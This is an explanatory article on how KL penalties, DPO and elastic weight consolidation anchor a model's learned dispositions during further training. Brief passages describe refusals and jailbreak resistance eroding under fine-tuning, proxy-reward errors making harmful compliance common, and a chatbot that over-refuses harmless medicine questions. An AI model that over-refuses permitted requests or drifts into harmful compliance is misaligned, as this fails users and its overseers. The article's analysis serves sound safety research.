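# Soft anchoring of learned values: KL penalties and elastic weight consolidation

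## What it means to freeze learned values partly

Soft anchoring means continuing to train a machine-learning system while penalizing departures from an earlier state of it, called the anchor. The anchor might be a version of a chatbot that reliably refuses to help build weapons, a behavior its developers want to keep while they teach the chatbot chemistry or law. The chatbot can still change, but larger changes incur larger penalties. There are two main ways to set the penalty. A KL penalty penalizes changes in the probabilities of the system's possible responses. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes in the system's internal numbers, most heavily those on which earlier learning depended.

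"Learned values" are stable tendencies in behavior that a system acquires through training, such as refusing harmful requests. The term does not imply that the system cares about anything.

### Training, reward and forgetting

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. Training shifts the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The learning rate sets the size of the steps. If a network chooses actions, its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat whose policy is to turn the heater on whenever the room is below 70 °F. For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is a written response. Reinforcement learning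 adjusts a policy to raise a reward, a score for what the policy does. Fine-tuning is further training of a network that has already learned a great deal, usually on a narrower set of examples.

In the early recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that Lambert describes, developers first fine-tune a text-predicting model on about ten thousand examples of instructions with good answers. They then collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the first model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The score is a proxy reward, meaning that it approximates what the designers want and is sometimes wrong. Leading developers now run many rounds of training, so a disposition learned in an early round has to survive all the later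 ones.

Learned values may not survive further training. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when a network loses earlier learning as it trains on something new. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, credit its description to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and Ratcliff in 1990. Forgetting happens because the same weights serve many tasks, and a loss function that measures only the new task does not protect the old ones.

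Current language models still show the effect. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found that scores for general abilities had fallen by an average of 33.2 percentage points. Three of the models had been trained to estimate nutrients from descriptions of meals in English. This training unintentionally reduced how often they recognised that a query had nothing to do with food, from 98.8% of the time to 22.6%, and they could respond to the greeting "Hello, world!" with an estimate of its carbohydrate content.

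Safety behaviour can be lost in the same way. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned models on chemistry, tool use and bar-exam questions while tracking nine older abilities, including refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Most of the loss was on tests that require a written response, which include both safety tests. Average scores may also understate the damage, since new successes can offset lost ones. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) therefore measures forgetting by counting the questions that a model answered correctly before a stage of training and wrongly after it.

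### The case against simply stopping

If later training erodes good dispositions, developers could stop training once the model has them. Another reason to stop is that continued training on a proxy reward fits the policy more and more closely to the proxy, including its errors. Lambert lists some of the milder results: repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but ends in an extremely wrong answer.

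Stopping learning also preserves whatever the system has learned wrongly by then. A chatbot that has learned to refuse harmful requests may also have learned to refuse harmless questions about medicines, and if it is frozen, it will keep refusing them. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the same dilemma for a hypothetical brain-like agent, whose desires either keep moving toward a flawed reward or stay where accidents of early training left them.

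Psychologists and neural-network researchers call the general form of this the stability-plasticity dilemma. Mermillod and colleagues treat it as a single continuum with catastrophic forgetting at one end and entrenchment, the tendency of early learning to resist later change, at the other. In simulations of word learning, networks ended up making fewer errors on the items they met first than on those they met later, even when the total amount of practice was equal. One proposed cause is that the weights had drifted into a region where the training rule barely changes them. Continued training therefore does not guarantee that a system stays correctable, and an anchor adds to any existing resistance.

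### From no restraint to full freezing

Restraints on training can be ranked roughly from weakest to strictest. At the weak end, developers train on the new data with no restraint. Next is a lower learning rate, either for all weights or for selected ones. "Soft-masking", one of the methods compared in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025), is selective and scales each weight's update according to its importance. Then comes a penalty on change, which adds a term to the loss that grows as the system moves away from its anchor. A hard limit is stricter and lets the system move freely only up to a boundary. Full freezing fixes all the weights. Developers can also combine these approaches, for example by freezing most of a network and training the rest.

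Partial freezing is easy to misread because lowering the learning rate and adding a penalty can look alike for a while. An example with one weight shows the difference.

Suppose the weight sits at 0, its value after the earlier training, and the new training would be best served by the value 1. Call the weight w. The new training pulls it toward 1 like a spring of stiffness *a*, so the pull is *a*(1 − w) and fades as the weight gets closer. A penalty pulls it back toward 0 like a second spring of stiffness *k*, with a pull of *k*w. The weight comes to rest where the two pulls are equal:

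*a*(1 − w) = *k*w, which gives w = *a*/(*a* + *k*).

If *a* = 1, the weight goes all the way to 1 when *k* = 0, because there is no penalty. It stops halfway, at 0.5, when *k* = 1, at 0.1 when *k* = 9, and at 0.001 when *k* = 999. A very large *k* nearly freezes the weight, although its final value is exactly 0 only in the limit. *k* is the penalty strength, which researchers usually write as beta for a KL penalty and lambda for EWC.

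The learning rate does not appear in the formula for the resting point, so it affects only how many steps the weight takes to get there. The table shows how the weight changes under each kind of restraint, again with *a* = 1.

| Restraint | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning rate 0.1) | 0.651 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Lower learning rate (0.01) | 0.096 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
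| Penalty with *k* = 9 (learning rate 0.01) | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Hard limit at 0.1 (learning rate 0.1) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Full freezing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After ten steps, the slowed weight and the penalised weight are close. After a thousand, the slowed weight has lost its old value completely, while the penalised one has stayed at 0.1 for most of the run. A lower learning rate delays the change, while a penalty changes where the weight settles.

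A developer who lowers the learning rate and also stops early can get much the same result as a penalty, but the protection lasts only until someone resumes training. *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) gives a rule of thumb for simple cases, in which one divided by the product of the learning rate and the number of steps acts like the strength of a penalty. Ten steps at a rate of 0.01 give a strength of 10, close to the penalty of about 9.5 that would hold the weight at 0.096 in the example. Zhao, Wang and colleagues proved an exact equivalence for sequences of linear regression tasks in *A Statistical Theory of Regularization-Based Continual Learning* (2024), given a suitably general form of learning rate.

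A lower learning rate merely delays change when the weight has only one place to end up. But large networks have many sets of weights that do equally well on the new task, and the learning rate affects which of them training finds. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four language models of about a billion weights each and compared runs at equal training loss. The runs with higher learning rates scored worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had turned further from the original ones. They suggest that doubling the size of a step roughly doubles the drift but less than doubles the improvement in the loss, so large steps cause more drift for the same progress.

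In one comparison by Joshi and colleagues, a model trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches of examples scored 1.03 points lower on a tool-use task but kept 9.27 points more of its older abilities. A carefully chosen learning rate is therefore a serious alternative to an explicit penalty, and experiments that compare a penalty with badly tuned plain training will make the penalty look better than it is. The learning rate still offers only indirect protection, because no term in the loss refers to the disposition that developers want to keep.

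Joshi and colleagues also tried something close to a hard limit on behaviour. They discarded every run in which the older abilities fell by more than two points and picked the best of the rest. For chemistry, this reduced the improvement only slightly. For bar-exam questions, the best permitted run of ordinary fine-tuning gained only 7.3 points, while a run that lost 9.9 points of older ability gained 23.3. How much a restraint limits improvement on a new task depends on how far that task conflicts with the old ones, and developers may not know that in advance.

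A hard limit and a penalty differ most when the pull of new training gets stronger. If *k* stays at 9 and *a* rises from 1 to 81, the penalised weight moves from 0.1 to 0.9, while a weight with a hard limit at 0.1 does not move. A penalty is soft in the sense that *k* determines how strong a pull a given change requires, but no setting of *k* rules the change out.

*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced EWC, also compares the penalty to a spring. The paper describes EWC as slowing down learning on important weights, which is a little misleading, since the formula adds a penalty to the loss and so shifts the point where the weights settle. Each weight gets its own stiffness, based on its Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a small change in that weight alters the network's output probabilities.

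### Measuring change in behaviour

The spring in the example measures change inside the network. That can be a poor guide to conduct, because a large change in one weight may leave every response as it was and a small change in another may alter many of them. A KL penalty measures the responses instead. It needs a number for how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence supplies it. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes x,

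D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)].

The KL divergence compares the two distributions one outcome at a time. Each outcome contributes its probability under P multiplied by the natural logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its probability under the other distribution. The sum of these contributions, measured in nats, is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose an earlier version of a chatbot refuses a certain harmful request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time. This earlier version is the reference policy, the fixed policy from which the penalty measures departure. After more training, the new policy refuses only half the time. The divergence of the new policy from the reference is

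0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

With the two policies in the opposite order, it is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The two results differ because KL divergence is not symmetric, so the common phrase "KL distance" is imprecise, as Lambert points out. The usual penalty in RLHF puts the new policy first, and this order heavily penalizes the model for doing often what the reference policy did rarely. If the reference policy had complied with the request only 1% of the time, the first figure would have risen to 1.61 nats and the second to just 0.64.

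### Two tests for an anchor

An anchor on learned values has to pass two tests. The retention test is whether the anchor preserves a disposition through training that is unrelated to it or would damage it. The correction test is whether designers can still change the disposition by deliberately training against it when it turns out to be wrong. Unrestrained training tends to do badly on the retention test, and full freezing fails the correction test by design.

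In the one-weight example with *k* = 9, unrelated training that pulls with stiffness 1 moves the weight to 0.1, and a correction that pulls with stiffness 81 moves it to 0.9. The anchor passes both tests because the correction pulls much harder. If harmful training pulled as hard as the correction, the weight would end in the same place under both, whatever the value of *k*, because the formula includes the strength of a pull but not whether the change is good. Designers could then lower *k* for the correction or move the anchor. Anyone else who controls the training could do the same, and someone who wants the safeguards gone could simply leave out the penalty.

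## The KL penalty toward a reference policy

As in the one-weight example, a little algebra shows where a KL penalty balances the pull of new training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on music and dialogue and applied it to language models that learn from human judgements. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still use it in 2026, although some recent training recipes leave it out.

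### The objective and its best policy

Training with the penalty searches for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is a prompt, y is a response and r is the reward. E stands for the average over the training prompts and the policy's responses to them. The reference policy π_ref is usually the model at the start of this stage of training. The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence from π_ref.

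Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for practical reasons. Their reward model was trained on samples of the original model's text, so its scores could become unreliable once the policy's text became very different. The penalty also kept responses varied and coherent. It protects a disposition such as refusing harmful requests only because the reference policy already has that disposition.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the derivation of the best policy in full. For a single prompt, the definition of KL divergence turns the objective into one sum over responses:

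Σ π(y) [r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum, so the task is now to minimise

Σ π(y) [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β].

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm:

Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The bottom of that fraction is nearly a probability distribution. Its values are never negative, but they add up to some number Z instead of 1. Dividing by Z fixes this and defines a new policy:

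π\*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The quantity to minimise can be written as KL(π ‖ π\*) − ln Z. Z does not depend on π, and the divergence has its minimum, zero, only when π and π\* are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, which is obtained by multiplying the reference probability of each response by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the total is 1.

This is the optimum over all possible policies, and a real network may not reach it. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward at various KL divergences for a small model. After two million training samples, the model's reward was still significantly below the optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

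### What happens to a rare response

Suppose the reference policy gives a better response with probability 0.001 and a worse one with probability 0.999, and the better response earns 1 more unit of reward. With β = 1, the optimal probability of the better response is 0.001 × 2.718 / (0.001 × 2.718 + 0.999), or about 0.0027. With β = 0.1, the multiplier rises from 2.718 to exp(10), or about 22,026, and the probability becomes 0.957.

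| β | Multiplier, exp(1/β) | Probability of the better response | Divergence from the reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0027 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.0073 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.129 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.957 | 6.43 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.999998 | 6.91 |

The change is far more abrupt than in the spring example because halving β squares the multiplier. The divergence levels off at ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, as the policy comes to always give a response that the reference gives one time in a thousand. For a one-in-a-million response, the limit is 13.8 nats, only twice as much. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of about 1.4 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million response to one half. If that response is compliance with a harmful request, a fairly small error in the reward can make it common.

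For any two responses a and b, Z cancels and leaves a rule about odds:

π\*(a)/π\*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp[(r(a) − r(b))/β].

Two responses with equal reward keep the odds they had relative to each other under the reference. If their rewards differ, those odds are multiplied by the exponential of the reward difference divided by β. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A value of β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known. Ziegler and colleagues fixed that scale by normalizing the rewards to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text sampled from the reference.

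A response with reference probability zero stays at zero, however high its reward. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, but long responses come close. Fifty tokens (words or pieces of words) with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁵⁰, so training on sampled responses will effectively never include such a response. *SAGE* (2026) describes the result for reasoning problems as stability gained by limiting exploration. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference gives every action some probability, so does the optimal policy. If a reference complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and complying lowers the reward by 1, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still complies about five times in a million.

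The objective averages only over training prompts, so the KL penalty measures changes in the policy only on those prompts. If a chatbot trains only on mathematics, the penalty does not increase when it starts refusing fewer harmful requests, unless the change also shows in its answers to mathematics questions.

### The reference as prior, the reward as evidence

Without the KL penalty, the policy that maximises reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring response, or divides it among those tied for first. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. It would occur even with a perfect reward, because any probability on a lower-scoring response lowers the average reward.

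The formula for π\* under the penalty has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the optimal policy is the posterior. In the example with β = 0.1, the prior odds are 999 to 1 against the better response, the evidence favours it by 22,026 to 1, and the posterior odds are about 22 to 1 in its favour. With β = 1, the same reward counts as evidence of only 2.7 to 1.

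Suppose the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and the KL penalty's coefficient β is 1. The optimal policy is then exactly the reference policy's distribution over texts, conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to AI safety in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. If a pretrained model is a predictor of text, then reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is one way to condition its predictions. They are unsure, however, whether this is the best way to understand models after RLHF.

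A typical reward model's score is not the log-probability of anything definite, so developers have to decide how much evidence a point of reward should count as. Bayes' rule does not determine this, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their Bayesian view gives limited guidance on such choices. They also mention an experimental finding that the view does not yet explain, which is that average reward during RLHF rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

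They also credit the penalty with preserving a model's fluency and variety, an effect that depends heavily on β. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-reward response ends up 22,026 times as likely as the other when β = 0.01. According to *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pressure to collapse comes from maximising average reward, and the KL term only opposes it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another difficulty, for tasks where answers are either right or wrong. At small β, the ideal policy spreads its probability over all the right answers in the reference's proportions, but a network can learn a single right answer much more easily, so training tends toward that.

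### Computing the penalty during training

There are far too many possible responses to sum over, so training estimates the divergence from samples. One step goes roughly as follows:

1. The current policy writes a response to a prompt.
2. The policy and a frozen copy of the reference each compute the probability of every token in the response, given the tokens before it.
3. The program subtracts the reference's log-probability from the policy's at each token and adds up the differences.
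4. It multiplies the sum by β and subtracts the result from the reward.
5. It adjusts the weights to make responses with a high net reward more likely.

Suppose the three tokens of a response have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 under the policy and 0.25, 0.8 and 0.6 under the reference. The differences in log-probability are 0.69, 0 and 0.41, which add up to 1.10 nats, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers the response's reward by 0.11. If the policy is less likely than the reference to write a response, the penalty is negative and raises the reward, but the average penalty over the policy's responses is always zero or more.

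The difference in step 3 is the K1 estimator. Many programs instead use K3, which for each token is ρ − 1 − ln ρ, where ρ is the reference's probability divided by the policy's. K3 is never negative and varies less from sample to sample. Some programs subtract the estimate from the reward, as in step 4, while others add it directly to the loss, as in GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning algorithm.

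Both estimators give the right divergence on average, but training depends on the gradient, the direction in which the penalty pushes the weights. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the average gradient for each combination and then trained two language models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on mathematics problems.

| Estimator | Where it goes | Average push on the weights | Training |
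|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | None | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of the opposite KL direction, token by token | Stable |

The penalty in the second row, with K1 in the loss, does not anchor the policy. The software treats the sampled response as fixed and computes only how its log-probability changes with the weights. Over many samples those changes cancel, because probabilities always add up to one. The program can therefore report a sensible divergence throughout the run even though the penalty isn't pulling the policy back toward the reference.

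K1 in the reward did better than K3 in the loss, the other stable combination. At β = 0.05, the 7-billion-weight model trained with K1 in the reward scored on average 6% higher on mathematics and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not part of the training. The other model's larger gain was on mathematics. The choice of estimator therefore affects general ability, but Shah and colleagues did not test refusals or other safety behaviour, so their results leave open how it affects dispositions.

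### Forward and reverse KL

Researchers call the usual order, with the new policy first, the reverse KL, and the opposite order the forward KL. The reverse KL is infinite if the new policy can produce a response that the reference cannot, and the forward KL is infinite if the reference can produce a response that the new policy cannot.

*TMPO* (2026), a paper on image generators, goes too far when it describes the reverse KL as letting a policy collapse onto one kind of output without penalty. An abandoned response adds nothing to the sum, but its probability has to move to other responses. If a policy always gives the same response, the penalty is −ln of that response's reference probability, which is 0.69 nats if the reference gave it half the time.

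The direction also changes the optimal policy, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes. With a forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (μ − r(y)),

where μ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the 0.001 example with β = 0.1, the reference's usual response keeps a probability of 0.100 under the forward penalty and 0.043 under the reverse. At β = 0.01 it keeps 0.010 under the forward penalty and about 4 × 10⁻⁴¹ under the reverse. So if the usual response is a refusal and the reward favours compliance, a weak forward penalty still leaves some refusals, while a weak reverse penalty leaves practically none. The reverse penalty is better at keeping out behaviour that the reference never showed.

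The forward and reverse KL also differ in how well they restore behavior the policy has already lost. Suppose the reference refuses a request 90% of the time and the policy now refuses 0.1% of the time. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives formulas for how each penalty pushes on a logit, the raw score that a network gives an option before converting scores to probabilities. Applied to the refusal logit, they give a push toward refusing of 0.899 for the forward KL and 0.009 for the reverse KL, about a hundred times weaker. The reverse KL is 2.3 nats, which is a large penalty, but it hardly changes with the logit. The policy almost never samples a refusal, so training on its own samples can seldom reinforce one.

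GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that the usual labels for the two directions of KL do not carry over neatly to a penalty on a reward. The reverse KL is commonly called "mode-seeking" because it settles on a few typical outputs, and the forward KL "mode-covering" because it spreads over all of them. When the KL is a penalty on a reward, its direction determines the family of optimal policies, and β selects one member of that family. The published version of the paper adds that both directions tend to produce a concentrated policy when β is low and all correct answers earn equal rewards. In practice, the choice of direction may depend on the task. The reverse KL worked better for mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), probably because the forward KL kept the model's answers more varied than was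 useful.

### Choosing the penalty strength

The simplest method is to fix β in advance. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people rated the results best when β was around 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

But a fixed β does not fix the amount of change. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds could end at quite different divergences. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β after each batch:

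e = (KL − target) / target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 e).

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 12, e is 0.2 and β rises by 2%. A divergence of 30 nats also raises β by 2%, because e is capped at 0.2, and at that rate β takes about 35 batches to double. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 for positive sentiment, over continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats over 24 tokens, the policy typically made each token about 1.5 times as likely as the reference did.

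More recent controllers also respond to the accumulated error and to how fast the error is changing. The one in *Pixelis* (2026) holds the divergence between 0.10 and 0.20 nats per token, or 10 to 20 nats over a 100-token response. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used a controller because the same β produced different divergences in models of different sizes. In one run with a target of 0.15, β had a median of 0.13 but ranged from 0.05 to 7.76.

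Controllers can set the KL penalty too high. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a run in which the policy had moved far from the original and the penalty grew until it dominated the objective, so reward began to fall partway through.

A controller also turns the penalty into something close to a hard limit on average change. With a fixed β, a stronger reward moves the policy further, as a stronger pull moved the weight in the spring example. With a controller, if every reward becomes ten times larger, β rises until it is also ten times larger, and the optimal policy is then the same as before. The controller therefore restrains deliberate corrections as firmly as accidental drift. When the divergence is below the target, the controller lowers β, which weakens the penalty on further change.

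Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between the two policies in the probability of any response, or any group of responses, to at most √(KL/2). *TMPO* applies the inequality to the forward KL, but it holds in both directions. If the KL on a given prompt is 0.02 nats, the refusal rate can have moved by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 100 points, so it no longer limits the change, and the targets of Ziegler and colleagues were well above 2 nats. An average KL across prompts guarantees even less. If 1% of the training prompts are harmful requests, an average of 0.02 nats is compatible with 2 nats on every one of them.

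Even an effective penalty preserves only what the reference policy contains. In experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error once reversed the reward but left the pull toward natural language in place, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text whatever the prompt.

### The implicit penalty in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, keeps the same objective but does without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. It starts by solving the formula for π\* for the reward:

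r(y) = β ln(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z.

Any policy can therefore stand in for a reward function, namely the one for which it would be optimal. DPO then assumes, following a standard model of choice, that people prefer one response to another with probability σ(d), where d is the difference in reward and σ(d) = 1/(1 + exp(−d)). The awkward term β ln Z is the same for both responses and cancels. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

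−ln σ(β [ln(π(w)/π_ref(w)) − ln(π(l)/π_ref(l))]).

Training lowers this loss by making w more likely relative to l than it was under the reference. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier supplied the true reward, Rafailov and colleagues trained with values of β from 0.05 to 5. At every level of divergence, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, even when PPO had access to the true reward.

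The anchor in DPO can be weaker than it appears. If people prefer w to l 90% of the time, the implied reward difference is ln 9, or about 2.2. The optimal policy then multiplies the reference's odds of w over l by 9 when β = 1, and by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, when β = 0.1. If every comparison in the data favours w, the loss keeps falling as the policy favours w more strongly, for any positive β. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a separate β for each training example.

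The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses, so training can lower it while making both less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses that are not in the data and do not appear in the loss. Lambert describes a partial remedy, an extra term that rewards the policy for keeping the preferred response likely in absolute terms.

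## Elastic weight consolidation: a penalty on changing important weights

A KL penalty covers only the prompts in the new training, so it can miss changes in other behaviour. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), developers first use examples from the old training to measure how much each weight matters to the old behaviour. During the new training, a penalty raises the loss when an important weight changes, whatever the new examples are about.

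Kirkpatrick and colleagues took the idea from experiments on mice. When a mouse learns a skill, some connections between its neurons grow stronger. The dendritic spines at those connections, small bumps where a neuron receives signals from others, become larger. They stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things, and the mouse can still perform the skill months later. When experimenters selectively erased the enlarged spines, the mouse forgot the skill. The erasures are the strongest evidence because they show that the skill depends on those spines. They do not show how a brain selects which connections to stabilise, and EWC uses statistics to make that selection.

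Many settings of a large network's weights perform equally well, so there is probably one near the old weights that handles both the old and new tasks. The penalty steers training toward it.

### Fisher information

EWC measures the importance of a weight by its Fisher information. For weight θᵢ this is

Fᵢ = E[(∂ ln p(y|x) / ∂θᵢ)²],

where x is an input from the old task and y is an output drawn from the network's own probabilities for that input. The derivative measures how fast the log-probability of the output changes as the weight changes. Squaring keeps increases and decreases from cancelling, and E averages over inputs and outputs. (For very small changes in the weights, Fisher information also determines the KL divergence.)

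Suppose a chatbot's probability of refusing a request depends on a single weight w, with p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)). The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p for a refusal and −p for compliance. The Fisher information is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

It is 0.25 when the chatbot refuses half the time, 0.09 at a refusal rate of 90% and 0.0099 at 99%. As refusals become more certain, a small change in the weight has less effect on them.

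### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

In Bayesian terms, training is a search for the most probable weights given the data. Let θ stand for all the weights, D_A for the old examples and D_B for the new ones. If the two sets of examples are independent once the weights are known, then

ln p(θ|D_A, D_B) = ln p(D_B|θ) + ln p(θ|D_A) − ln p(D_B|D_A).

The first term on the right is the new-task loss with its sign reversed. The last term does not depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. The middle term contains everything the old examples contribute. It is the probability of each possible setting of the weights after the old training. No computer could store that distribution for a large network, so EWC approximates it.

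The old training ended at weights θ_A, where the old-task loss was at a minimum and its slope was zero. Near that point the loss looks like a bowl:

−ln p(θ|D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ_A) + constant.

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the bowl curves in each direction. This step, called the Laplace approximation, replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian, a bell curve centred on θ_A. The curve is narrow for weights that the old examples determine closely and wide for the others.

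For a network with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out the two simplifications that make it manageable. If the network predicts the old examples almost perfectly, H is roughly the number of old examples, N_A, times the Fisher information matrix. EWC then keeps only the diagonal of that matrix, which has one entry per weight and leaves out interactions between weights. The loss for the new training becomes

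L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ)²,

where L_B is the loss on the new task alone.

As Huszár explains, the penalty strength λ takes the place of N_A. If L_B is an average over N_B new examples instead of a sum, the derivation gives λ = N_A/N_B. In practice, researchers choose λ by trial and error. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for video games, and other experiments have used values above 10,000.

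### The algorithm

1. Train the network on the old task and save its weights, θ_A.
2. Run old examples through the trained network. For each one, compute the derivative of the output's log-probability with respect to every weight, and square it.
3. Average the squares to get one Fisher value per weight. The old examples are no longer necessary after this.
4. Train on the new task. At every step, add λFᵢ(θᵢ − θ_A,ᵢ) to the gradient for weight i.
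5. Before a third task, compute Fisher values for the second and update the penalty.

The penalty pulls each weight toward its anchor like a spring with stiffness λFᵢ. The method stores two extra numbers per weight, the anchor and the Fisher value, and its running time grows linearly with both the number of weights and the number of examples.

A large λ can make training unstable. Under plain gradient descent, the penalty multiplies a weight's distance from its anchor by 1 − ηλFᵢ at each step, where η is the learning rate. If ηλFᵢ exceeds 2, the weight overshoots its anchor by more each time.

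### An example with two weights

Suppose two weights start at 0 and the new-task loss is ½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so any two values that add up to 1 solve the task. The first weight matters a lot to the old task and the second hardly matters, with Fisher values of 100 and 0.01. Let λ = 1.

Write e for the remaining error, 1 − w₁ − w₂. Training stops when each spring pulls back as hard as the error pulls forward:

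100w₁ = e and 0.01w₂ = e.

This gives w₁ = e/100 and w₂ = 100e. Substituting both into the definition of e gives e = 1/101.01, or about 0.0099. The table compares this result with that of a uniform penalty, which gives both springs the same stiffness. The old-task cost is the estimated rise in the old-task loss, ½(100w₁² + 0.01w₂²).

| Penalty | w₁ | w₂ | New task learned | Old-task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
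| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100% | 12.5 |
| Uniform, stiffness 50 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 4% | 0.018 |
| Uniform, stiffness 0.02 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 99% | 12.3 |
| EWC | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 99% | 0.005 |

EWC learns almost the whole task by changing the second weight. No uniform stiffness can match it, because the two weights always move equally under a uniform penalty, and moving the first one causes the damage.

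The result depends on having a second weight that is free to move. If the new task's loss were instead ½(w₁ − 1)², which is lowest at w₁ = 1, EWC would move w₁ only to 1/101, about 1% of the way. The result also depends on accurate Fisher values. If the second weight's true importance were 1 instead of 0.01, EWC would still move it to 0.99, and the old-task loss would rise by 0.49, a hundred times the estimate.

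### The original experiments

Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each task used a different random shuffle of the pixels, applied to every image, so the tasks were equally hard but needed different solutions. Under plain training, accuracy on the first task fell quickly once the second began. A uniform penalty reduced this drop but kept the network from learning the second task properly. With EWC, the network learned the second and third tasks and kept its accuracy on the first. Over a longer sequence of tasks, its errors grew only modestly, while performance deteriorated under plain training with dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting.

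They also compared the Fisher values for pairs of tasks to see whether the network used separate weights for each one. When the tasks differed greatly, the network used different weights in the layers near the input but reused the same ones in the layers near the output. In a chatbot, the same weights could support both a safety disposition and an ordinary skill, and the penalty would then restrain changes to both.

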